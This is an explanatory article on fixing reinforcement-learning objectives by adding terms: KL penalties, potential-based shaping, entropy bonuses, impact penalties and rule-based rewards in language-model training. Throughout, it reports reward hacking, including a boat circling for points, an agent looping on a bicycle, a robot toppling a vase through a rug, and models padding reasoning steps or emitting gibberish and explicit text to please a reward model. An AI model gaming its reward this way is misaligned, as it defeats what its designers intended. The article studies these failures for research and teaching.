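# Patching AI objectives with added terms: KL penalties, entropy bonuses, impact penalties and rules

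## What does it mean to fix an objective by adding a term?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The method has produced game-playing programs and robot controllers, and it is now a standard stage in training language models. Its weak point is the scoring rule, because the optimiser strengthens whatever behaviour the rule rewards, including behaviour the designers never meant to reward. When designers discover such a fault, they often keep the rule and add a penalty for what they dislike or a bonus for what they want more of.

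A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trained language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that stands in for it during training. Designers use a proxy because, according to the Fudan University survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

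In the best-known case, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players see the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning worked, but the agent had found a way to earn a high proxy reward (points) without earning the true reward (finishing the race).

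*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. In one example, a robot works in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning two rooms is worth more. Adding a second term, a point for the bedroom, removes all such reversals, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

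That result depends on there being only a short list of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent may choose randomly among its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. An added term will therefore hardly ever remove every bad case, and can at best keep the optimiser away from them.

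### The general form

Designers who add terms to an objective train the policy to

maximise E[R] + Σᵢ λᵢTᵢ

Here R is the proxy reward, and E[R] is its average over everything the policy might do. Each added term Tᵢ measures something the proxy reward leaves out, and its weight λᵢ sets how much the term counts relative to the main reward. A penalty has a minus sign.

Four families of term account for most of the research:

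- A KL penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model that training started from; the KL divergence, counted in units called nats, is the measure of distance.
- An entropy bonus measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and is largest when all choices are equally likely.
- An impact penalty measures how much the agent changes the world beyond what its task requires.
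- A rule-based term measures how well a response complies with written rules, for example that a refusal should contain a short apology.

The first two depend on the policy's probabilities, the other two on what the agent does or writes.

Researchers with quite different worries have written objectives in the same form, as a main term minus a weighted penalty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered very powerful future systems and wrote the agent's goal as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is its weight. For language models, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives r = r_θ − λr_reg, where r_θ is the score from a reward model, r_reg is the penalty, and λ is its weight. A reward model is a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and training against it is called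 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An objective can have more than one added term. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI added to the reward a bonus for predicting ordinary text well, because the preference training had made the model worse at standard language tasks.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that the true reward can always be written as the proxy reward plus a correction. Every faulty objective therefore has an added term that would fix it perfectly, but the designers do not know what that term is.

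### Why add, when one could rewrite?

The plainest reason to add a term rather than correct the main reward is cost. OpenAI's suggestions for the boat were to imitate human players, collect human evaluations, or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, all of which require new data. In language models, the main reward often rests on thousands of human comparisons. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that when annotators at OpenAI ranked replies to people who had mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country. Correcting such a preference in the data often means relabelling it or collecting more, which is slow and expensive. Mu and colleagues instead left unchanged a reward model trained only for helpfulness and added a weighted sum of rule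 scores to its output. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers hand-labelled only 518 responses to tune its instructions.

A designer can usually see what is wrong with an objective only after an optimiser has worked on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the usual routine as a loop in which the designer specifies a reward, trains a policy, watches its behaviour, edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive, and trains again. They call this slow and ad hoc, and propose to automate the edit. Their method shows a judge pairs of behaviours, one from the policy trained on the proxy and one from a trusted reference policy, and learns a correction from the judge's choices. It leaves the proxy unchanged where it already matches those choices, and elsewhere it tends to lower the score of the bad behaviour. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this needed substantially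 fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The judge was simulated, so the reduction with real people is still to be measured, but the result supports the intuition behind patching, which is that a reward can produce terrible behaviour while being wrong in only a few places.

A language model from January 2025 illustrates both reasons. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a reward for correct final answers and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But the model also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, which nothing in the reward discouraged. The reward had worked too well to discard, so for the successor model, R1, the developers added a language-consistency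 score, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. (They changed other things too, including a preliminary round of training on readable examples.) When they tested the score separately, it slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning readable to people. This is a fair example of an ordinary, successful patch, in which the fault was easy to see and count and fixing it did little harm to performance.

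### The robot and the vase

The standard teaching example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is quicker. A few invented numbers make the example precise.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points minus the number of minutes it takes. The direct route breaks the vase and takes 2 minutes, for a score of 8. The careful route takes 5 minutes, for a score of 5. The optimiser picks the direct route, so the designers add a penalty of 4 points for touching the vase. The direct route now scores 4 and the careful route still scores 5, so the optimiser picks the careful route.

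However, the robot can also take a third route, in which it nudges the rug the vase stands on, which makes the vase topple a little later. This route takes 3 minutes, and the robot never touches the vase.

| Route | Minutes | Original score | Score with the penalty | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 8 | 4 | broken |
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | intact |
| Rug | 3 | 7 | 7 | broken |

The rug route was always available, but the optimiser didn't choose it because it scored 7 points and another route scored 8. The penalty lowered the other route's score, which left the rug route as the best option. If a broken vase is really 20 points worse for the owner, the original robot's true reward was −12 (8 minus 20) and the patched robot's is −13 (7 minus 20). The patched robot still breaks the vase, takes a minute longer to clean, and makes the cause of the breakage harder to spot.

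Much of the research on added terms deals with three questions that arise in this small example. One is whether the term measures the right thing. The designers cared about whether the vase broke, but their term measured contact with it. Raising the penalty from 4 to 400 would change nothing, since the rug route never incurs it. Penalizing a broken vase, however it broke, would lower the rug route's score to 3 and make the careful route score highest again. That term would still cover only one object. Amodei and colleagues ask what happens when there are "many different kinds of 'vase'", such as electrical sockets and walls, and doubt that designers can list every possible disruption. This doubt motivates impact penalties, which are meant to measure disruption in general.

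The designers must also decide how large to make the weight. The direct route beats the careful one by 3 points, so any penalty above 3 is enough. With a penalty of 2, the robot would still smash the vase, because the direct route would score 6 and the careful one 5. The designers can work this out only because they know every route's score in this example, which they never would in practice. They also can't play safe by choosing an enormous number. If we leave the rug aside and give the careful route a one-in-ten risk of brushing the vase, each point of penalty lowers that route's expected score by a tenth of a point. Beyond a penalty of 50, the expected score falls below zero, and a robot that scores 0 for staying in its dock does best by never cleaning. If the main reward has no upper limit, a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein require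 the task score to be bounded and the impact penalty to be unbounded.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish negative side effects, where the objective leaves out something that matters, from reward hacking in a narrower sense, where a solution satisfies the letter of the objective but defeats its purpose. In their terms, the direct route causes a side effect, while the rug route hacks the penalty. Experiments are needed to show whether real optimisers find such routes and whether they keep finding them after each repair.

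### Terms that repair and terms that help training

Some terms are added because training is difficult even when the objective is right. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) describes two common ones. An entropy bonus keeps the policy trying varied actions, so it doesn't settle too early on the first one that works. A KL penalty between successive versions of the policy prevents abrupt changes that could ruin what the policy has already learned.

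A term meant to repair an objective has to change which behaviour scores best, whereas a training aid should only make the best behaviour easier to reach. A penalty on the distance between successive policies leaves the best behaviour unchanged because it shrinks to zero once the policy stops changing. A penalty on the distance from a fixed starting model does not fade in this way, so it continues to shape the final result.

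Problems start when a term added for one purpose ends up serving the other. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat race failure to a shaping reward. The targets gave small rewards meant to guide the agent toward the finish, but they made circling the lagoon the best policy. On this reading, the flaw in this famous wrong objective was itself an added term, although by OpenAI's account the game's makers chose the scoring and the researchers adopted it.

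The KL penalty in RLHF is designed both to aid training and to guard against reward hacking. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and subtracted a KL term from the reward model's score. They explained that the term acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy exploring and stops it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and that it also keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. This second effect gives only limited protection against reward hacking, because the reward model's errors remain in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" that restricts how far the policy can move and so how much harm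 a bad proxy can do.

Details of the set-up can make the same formula serve one purpose more than the other. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI used a KL penalty with a very small weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. Because the reference keeps moving, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but sets no fixed limit on how far it ends up from where it began. Stiennon and colleagues kept their reference fixed, so their penalty restrained the total distance, and a single weight had to set both the amount of exploration and the closeness to familiar summaries. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that requiring a policy to stay where the proxy is accurate also limits how much it can learn.

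## When does an added reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. It is most useful when the main reward is sparse, meaning the agent receives it rarely, often only when it finishes the task. An agent that starts by acting at random may never finish, leaving it nothing to learn from. Small rewards for progress give it feedback at every step, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

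Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

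### Why the loop makes a profit

Klassen (2016) works through a simplified version of the bicycle problem in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The road is a row of four positions with the goal just beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions, in either direction, and earns 100 for the final step into the goal. If it rides straight from the first position to the goal, it takes three ordinary steps and the final one, and scores 97. If it turns back for one step and then rides forward again, it loses 2 more points, so it does best to go straight.

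Now suppose the designers add 3 points for every step forward along the row. A forward step now earns a net 2 points, while a backward step still loses 1. A loop of one step back and one step forward, which used to lose 2 points, now gains 1. The agent still gets 100 points for reaching the goal, but it can always raise its score by making one more loop before it arrives. The reappearing targets in the CoastRunners lagoon had the same effect.

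### Paying for position instead of movement

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, identified a form of added reward that cannot create such a profit. The designers first assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of the environment. It might measure how close the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

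F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times, and so on; if γ is 1, there is no discounting. The agent gains points when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses them when it returns. Ng and colleagues prove that for any choice of Φ, the policies with the highest expected total reward are the same with or without the added reward.

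The proof rests on adding up the payments. Take a trip of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and discount each payment according to when it arrives:

- The first step pays γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- The second step pays γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- The third step pays γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as in any telescoping sum. The total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and for a trip of T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever states the agent visited in between. The first term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task never ends, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

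Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking does not change. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. For the same reason, adding a potential term to a correct reward does not make the reward hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

We can rerun the bicycle loop without discounting, using potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. The proof requires the goal to have a potential of zero, but without discounting only differences in potential matter, so subtracting 9 from every potential would meet that requirement without changing the result. A forward step along the row earns 3 extra points, as before, but a backward step now loses 3 extra. Including the original reward, the forward step earns 2 points and the backward step loses 4, so the loop loses 2 points, the same as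 under the original reward alone.

| Route to the goal | Original reward | With the one-way bonus | With the potential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| After 1 loop | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| After 10 loops | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential term adds 9 points to every route, whereas the one-way bonus adds more the longer the agent delays.

The added reward should be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because leaving out the discount factor γ can let an agent gain reward by going in a loop. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designers add the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. An agent that moves from potential 0 to 3 and back gains 3 points, then loses 3 one step later, which is discounted to 2.7. The loop gives a net gain of 0.3, before any penalty for the steps. With the correct formula, the agent gains 2.7 and then loses 3, which is again discounted to 2.7, so the net gain is zero.

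The designers must also set the potential to zero when the task ends. Otherwise, a bicycle that ran out of time at the last position before the goal would keep 9 points for having come close. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives both conditions for language-model agents that work over a fixed number of turns: the discount in the added term must match the discount in the objective, and the potential after the last turn must be zero. It also lets the potential depend on everything that has happened so far, which suits a language model because its situation is the whole conversation.

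A poor choice of Φ can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. The ideal potential of a state is the highest total reward the agent can expect from there. With that potential, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Finding the ideal potential exactly would require solving the task, so designers estimate it. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each move succeeded with probability 0.8, and they estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

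### Why other bonuses carry no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any added reward outside the potential form may make a bad policy optimal unless the designers know more about the environment. That condition matters because many other bonuses are harmless in a particular environment. On Klassen's road, a bonus of 1.5 points for each forward step would be safe, because the loop loses 2 points without the bonus and would still lose half a point with it. But if each step lost half a point instead of 1, the loop would gain half a point with the same bonus. Designers who know every penalty can check a bonus this way, but those who don't know how the environment will respond can rely only on the potential form.

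This is roughly because any other bonus can add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states. One can then always imagine an environment where the route with the larger total bonus is slightly worse by the original reward, but the bonus makes it the preferred choice.

Giving each bonus only once prevents loops, but it does not guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions generated by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still change the agent's preferred route. If a detour loses the agent 2 points but passes a milestone worth 3, the agent takes the detour. A bonus that repeats at every step is worse in a task that can end, because the agent may collect more reward by delaying the end.

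Some researchers respond by leaving out the extra rewards. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software that surrounds a language-model agent, and proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the best policy. In its experiments, the controller receives a reward only for the quality of the finished task.

### Why the guarantee cannot cover a repair

The theorem is useful when the objective is already right, but it also means that a potential-based reward cannot correct a wrong one. The cleaning robot, for example, scored 8 points for the direct route that breaks the vase and 5 for the careful route. Suppose there is no discounting and the designers give every state with a broken vase a potential of −4. The robot loses 4 points when the vase breaks, as it would under an ordinary penalty. However, the potential has to be zero when the task ends, so the robot gets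 the 4 points back on its last step. The direct route still scores 8 in total, so the robot still breaks the vase.

If the designers withhold the refund, the direct route scores 4, the rug route scores 3, and the careful route scores highest with 5. This repair works only because the term no longer meets the theorem's conditions. No choice of Φ can repair the objective while meeting them, because a repair has to change which policy scores best and a potential term never does. Adding a potential term to a faulty objective preserves the fault and may help the agent find it sooner.

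DeepMind describes the targets in the boat race as only guidance. If that is right, the designers could have replaced the target points with a potential for progress along the course, and circling the lagoon would have earned nothing. In OpenAI's account the points were the main reward, and then circling the lagoon would have remained the best behaviour whatever potential term the designers added. Impact penalties, rule scores and KL penalties against a fixed model all change the optimum on purpose, so their designers need some other reason to trust them.

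### Shaping language models on multi-step tasks

As in the bicycle example, language-model agents may find out only at the end of a long task whether they succeeded, so researchers add process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers plus a score from a second model for each step of reasoning. Because the step scores were added together, extra steps raised the reward, and the model padded its solutions with empty steps. Its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell from 24.9 percent before training to 11.2 percent, while training with only the reward for correct answers raised it to 30.6 percent.

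Gao and colleagues then rewarded the model with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Over a whole solution these differences cancel, leaving only the first step's score and the reward for a correct answer, so padding adds no reward. Accuracy recovered to 30.7 percent, and to 31.4 percent when the researchers also capped the scores. The model writes the first step itself and can still gain by making it look good, so this is not strictly a potential term. The change removed the damage, but the step scores then added very little to what the model learned from the reward for correct answers alone.

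Later work has reported larger gains. In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching for information. Their potential is the log-likelihood that a separate teacher model assigns to the correct answer, and the added reward for each round of reasoning and searching is the resulting increase in that potential. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave 11.8 percent more answers that exactly matched the correct one than it did with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

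*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) applies the idea to agents that carry out tasks on websites. A large model divided each task into subgoals, and the researchers trained a second model to estimate progress through them as a number P between 0 and 1. The agent's reward became r + α[P(s′) − P(s)], where r is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight. On the 165 tasks of the benchmark WebArena-Lite, a 12-billion-parameter model succeeded 30.9 percent of the time after learning from demonstrations. Further training raised this to 35.1 percent with an earlier reinforcement learning method and 43.0 percent with the new one, a difference of about 13 tasks between the two methods.

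Unlike the flags in the 1999 grid, these subgoals were optional. In validation runs, about 40 percent of the successful attempts skipped at least one. A flat bonus for each subgoal would give those attempts less reward than attempts that completed them all, whereas a true potential term would add the same total to every attempt from the same starting point. Wang and colleagues' formula is close to a potential term but leaves out the discount factor. Their progress model also keeps changing during training, while the original theorem assumes a fixed potential. They acknowledge that practical methods of this kind, including their own, relax the guarantee to give the agent a signal it can learn from.

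*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) openly gives up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged. It addresses the tendency of ordinary training to penalise every action in a failed attempt equally. In one household task, an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. One failed attempt opened the cabinet before going wrong, and another repeated a useless command, yet both actions could be penalised similarly. *PGPO* sets the potential of a situation to the average result of all attempts that passed through it, so opening the cabinet earns credit if other attempts succeeded from there. It then rescales the differences in potential between situations and uses them as a separate training signal instead of adding them to the reward.

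With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 79.1 percent of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 78.5 percent for the best earlier method. On unfamiliar household tasks it succeeded 90.8 percent of the time, slightly below an earlier method's 92.2 percent. In tests with a smaller model on familiar household tasks, adding the signal at full strength lowered success from 89.7 to 87.6 percent. When the researchers reduced the signal's weight on tasks the agent already did well, success rose to 93.0 percent.

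## What does a KL penalty do to a language model?

A KL penalty lowers a policy's score more the further the policy differs from its reference policy. Unlike a potential-based term, it changes which policy scores best, and a short calculation gives that policy exactly.

Suppose the trained policy gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and the reference policy gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). The KL divergence between them is

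KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become. It is 0 if the response is as likely as before and 1 if it is e (about 2.7) times as likely. The sum weights each logarithm by how often the trained policy gives that response. The total, in nats, is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the policies matters, because KL(π_ref‖π) weights responses by how often the reference gives them and usually has a different value.

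In RLHF, designers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score and β is the weight of the penalty.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, so that x can be left out. Four steps lead to the best policy.

1. The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so we can move it inside the logarithm. The objective becomes −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
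2. The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) resemble probabilities but do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each by it, which gives a proper policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Written with π*, the objective is β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).
4. Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference policy and the rewards. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

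*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a proof along these lines. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy gives an honest answer 50 percent of the time, a padded answer 49 percent and an exploit 1 percent, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1.5 and 5. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.50 × 2.72 = 1.36, 0.49 × 4.48 = 2.20 and 0.01 × 148 = 1.48. These add up to 5.04, so the exploit's share is 29 percent.

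| Policy | Honest | Padded | Exploit | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.29 | 0 |
| Best at β = 2 | 42% | 52% | 6% | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Best at β = 1 | 27% | 44% | 29% | 2.40 | 0.78 |
| Best at β = 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 94% | 4.79 | 4.12 |

Modest changes to β have large effects because it appears in an exponent. The odds of the exploit against the honest answer rise 7-fold at β = 2, 55-fold at β = 1 and almost 3,000-fold at β = 0.5. Even at β = 2, where the exploit is still rare, the padded answer has replaced the honest one as the most common.

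A larger β makes the exploit rarer, but no finite β brings it back down to the 1 percent it started with, because it has the highest reward. A response that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. This offers little protection in practice, because standard language models give every possible response some probability. An exploit that starts ten times rarer needs only 2.3β more points of reward to reach the same odds, although it may take a long time to turn up in training.

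### The penalty as a way of weighing evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence supports it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution. In the example, the evidence from the rewards favours the exploit over the honest answer by 55 to 1 when β = 1 but by only 7 to 1 when β = 2, which is why *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty as modest.

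On this reading, the penalty both restrains training and keeps the model's responses varied. Without it, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be a fault even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce a range of responses. They cite earlier work in which training on reward alone made models less fluent and more repetitive, in tasks from translation to code generation.

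In the Bayesian view, training can go wrong in two ways: the target π* may be a bad one, or training may fail to reach it. The exploit in the example comes from a bad target, since the update is correct but the evidence is false. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, measured the second kind of failure in a test with a known reward function. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many texts from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, their policy still fell well short of that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

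Designers can also choose a target distribution that contains a ban. For a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest giving every response with a curse word a probability of zero and leaving the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A finite reward with a KL penalty can only bring the probability of the banned responses close to zero.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without a KL penalty ruins the model. They also cite a related method that matches a target distribution and works about as well as RLHF, even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. But for the objective used in RLHF, the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions lead to the same π*, so a perfectly trained model would behave the same under either. The choice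 between them only changes how designers think about the target. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view is little help with practical choices such as the size of β.

### Training on preferences directly

The formula for π* can also be solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

This is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents DPO as a consequence of the KL-penalised optimum. Reward models in RLHF commonly treat the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the difference can be computed from the probabilities that the two policies assign to the responses.

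DPO therefore adjusts the policy until β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, by the margin that the preferences imply. In the example with β = 1, the exploit becomes 29.5 times as likely as before and the honest answer 0.54 times as likely. The logarithm of 29.5/0.54 is 4, which is the difference between the two responses' rewards. DPO never computes a KL divergence during training, but it still applies the penalty because it measures every change against the reference policy. It matches RLHF exactly only if people's preferences follow the assumed formula and training reaches the optimum.

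### From music to InstructGPT

Jaques and colleagues used KL control in 2017 to fine-tune a sequence-generating model with rewards based on music theory. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, combined KL control with human preferences and applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They subtracted β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward for each response, which on average equals the KL penalty. Like Stiennon and colleagues a year later, they wanted to preserve variety and keep the text within the range where the reward model was reliable. They also relied on the penalty to keep story continuations coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only whether the text was positive or vividly descriptive.

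In one experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Without the KL penalty, the model answered different prompts with the same string of gibberish, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!". The classifier rated this 99.97 percent positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus only made the gibberish more varied.

A coding error then reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced nonsense, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model went on writing natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. The penalty had kept the text fluent, but it could not correct the reversed reward.

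For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). The reference was a version of GPT-3 that had learned from human demonstrations. The model still became worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues added the bonus for predicting ordinary text:

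E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + γ·E[log π(x)]

In the last term, x is a passage from GPT-3's training text, and γ is the weight. The bonus greatly reduced the losses on the tests and hardly changed how often labellers preferred the model's answers.

The KL penalty covers only the responses the model writes to the training prompts, which came from customers and were mostly requests to write, brainstorm or answer questions. A skill those prompts rarely require can therefore get worse without raising the penalty much. The pretraining term covers ordinary text of every kind. It is also a form of KL penalty, because raising the probability the model gives to a body of text is the same as reducing the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. The text takes the place of the reference model, and the order of the two distributions is reversed.

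### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training software can't compute the KL divergence exactly because a language model has too many possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from responses the policy has just written. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, and the software can calculate the penalty one token at a time.

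*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the two most common estimates of the KL divergence. K1 is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled token. K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is π_ref/π. For the best policy at β = 1, with each answer treated as a single token, a sample of the honest answer gives −0.62 with K1 and 0.24 with K3, while a sample of the exploit gives 3.38 with K1 and 2.42 with K3. Over many samples, both average 0.78 nats, the true divergence. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

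But an estimate with the right average can still push the model in the wrong direction. A change to the model alters both the log ratio of each response and how often the model gives that response, and both affect the divergence. If the designers subtract the estimate from the reward, training accounts only for the change in how often responses appear. If they add it to the loss, the quantity that the software minimises, training accounts only for the change in the estimate itself.

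With K1, the change in the log ratios averages to zero because probabilities add up to 1. K1 in the reward therefore gives the intended penalty, and K1 in the loss gives no penalty on average, only noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that, when training on a single choice, K3 in the loss reduces KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the reverse order. This changes the best policy. By the paper's formula, the exploit in the three-answer example would have a probability of about 74 percent at β = 1, instead of 29 percent. The reversed divergence averages over the reference's answers, and only one in a hundred of those is the exploit, so the penalty comes almost entirely from the other answers becoming rarer.

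GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek-AI used to train R1, puts K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos regard this as a bug, and found similar problems in widely used open-source software. Its effect depends on how far the policy moves. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and it stayed close to the reference, K3 in the loss and a correct implementation gave about the same reward for the same divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two policies started far apart, K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

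Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with all four combinations.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average effect | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended penalty | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 | Loss | No penalty, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Part of the penalty's effect missing | Partial or complete collapse |
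| K3 | Loss | Close to the reversed penalty | Stable, with lower scores |

At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored on average 6 percent higher on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences. K1 in the reward therefore seems reliably better, but the size of its advantage is hard to predict. The results also mean that two teams reporting the same β may be applying different penalties.

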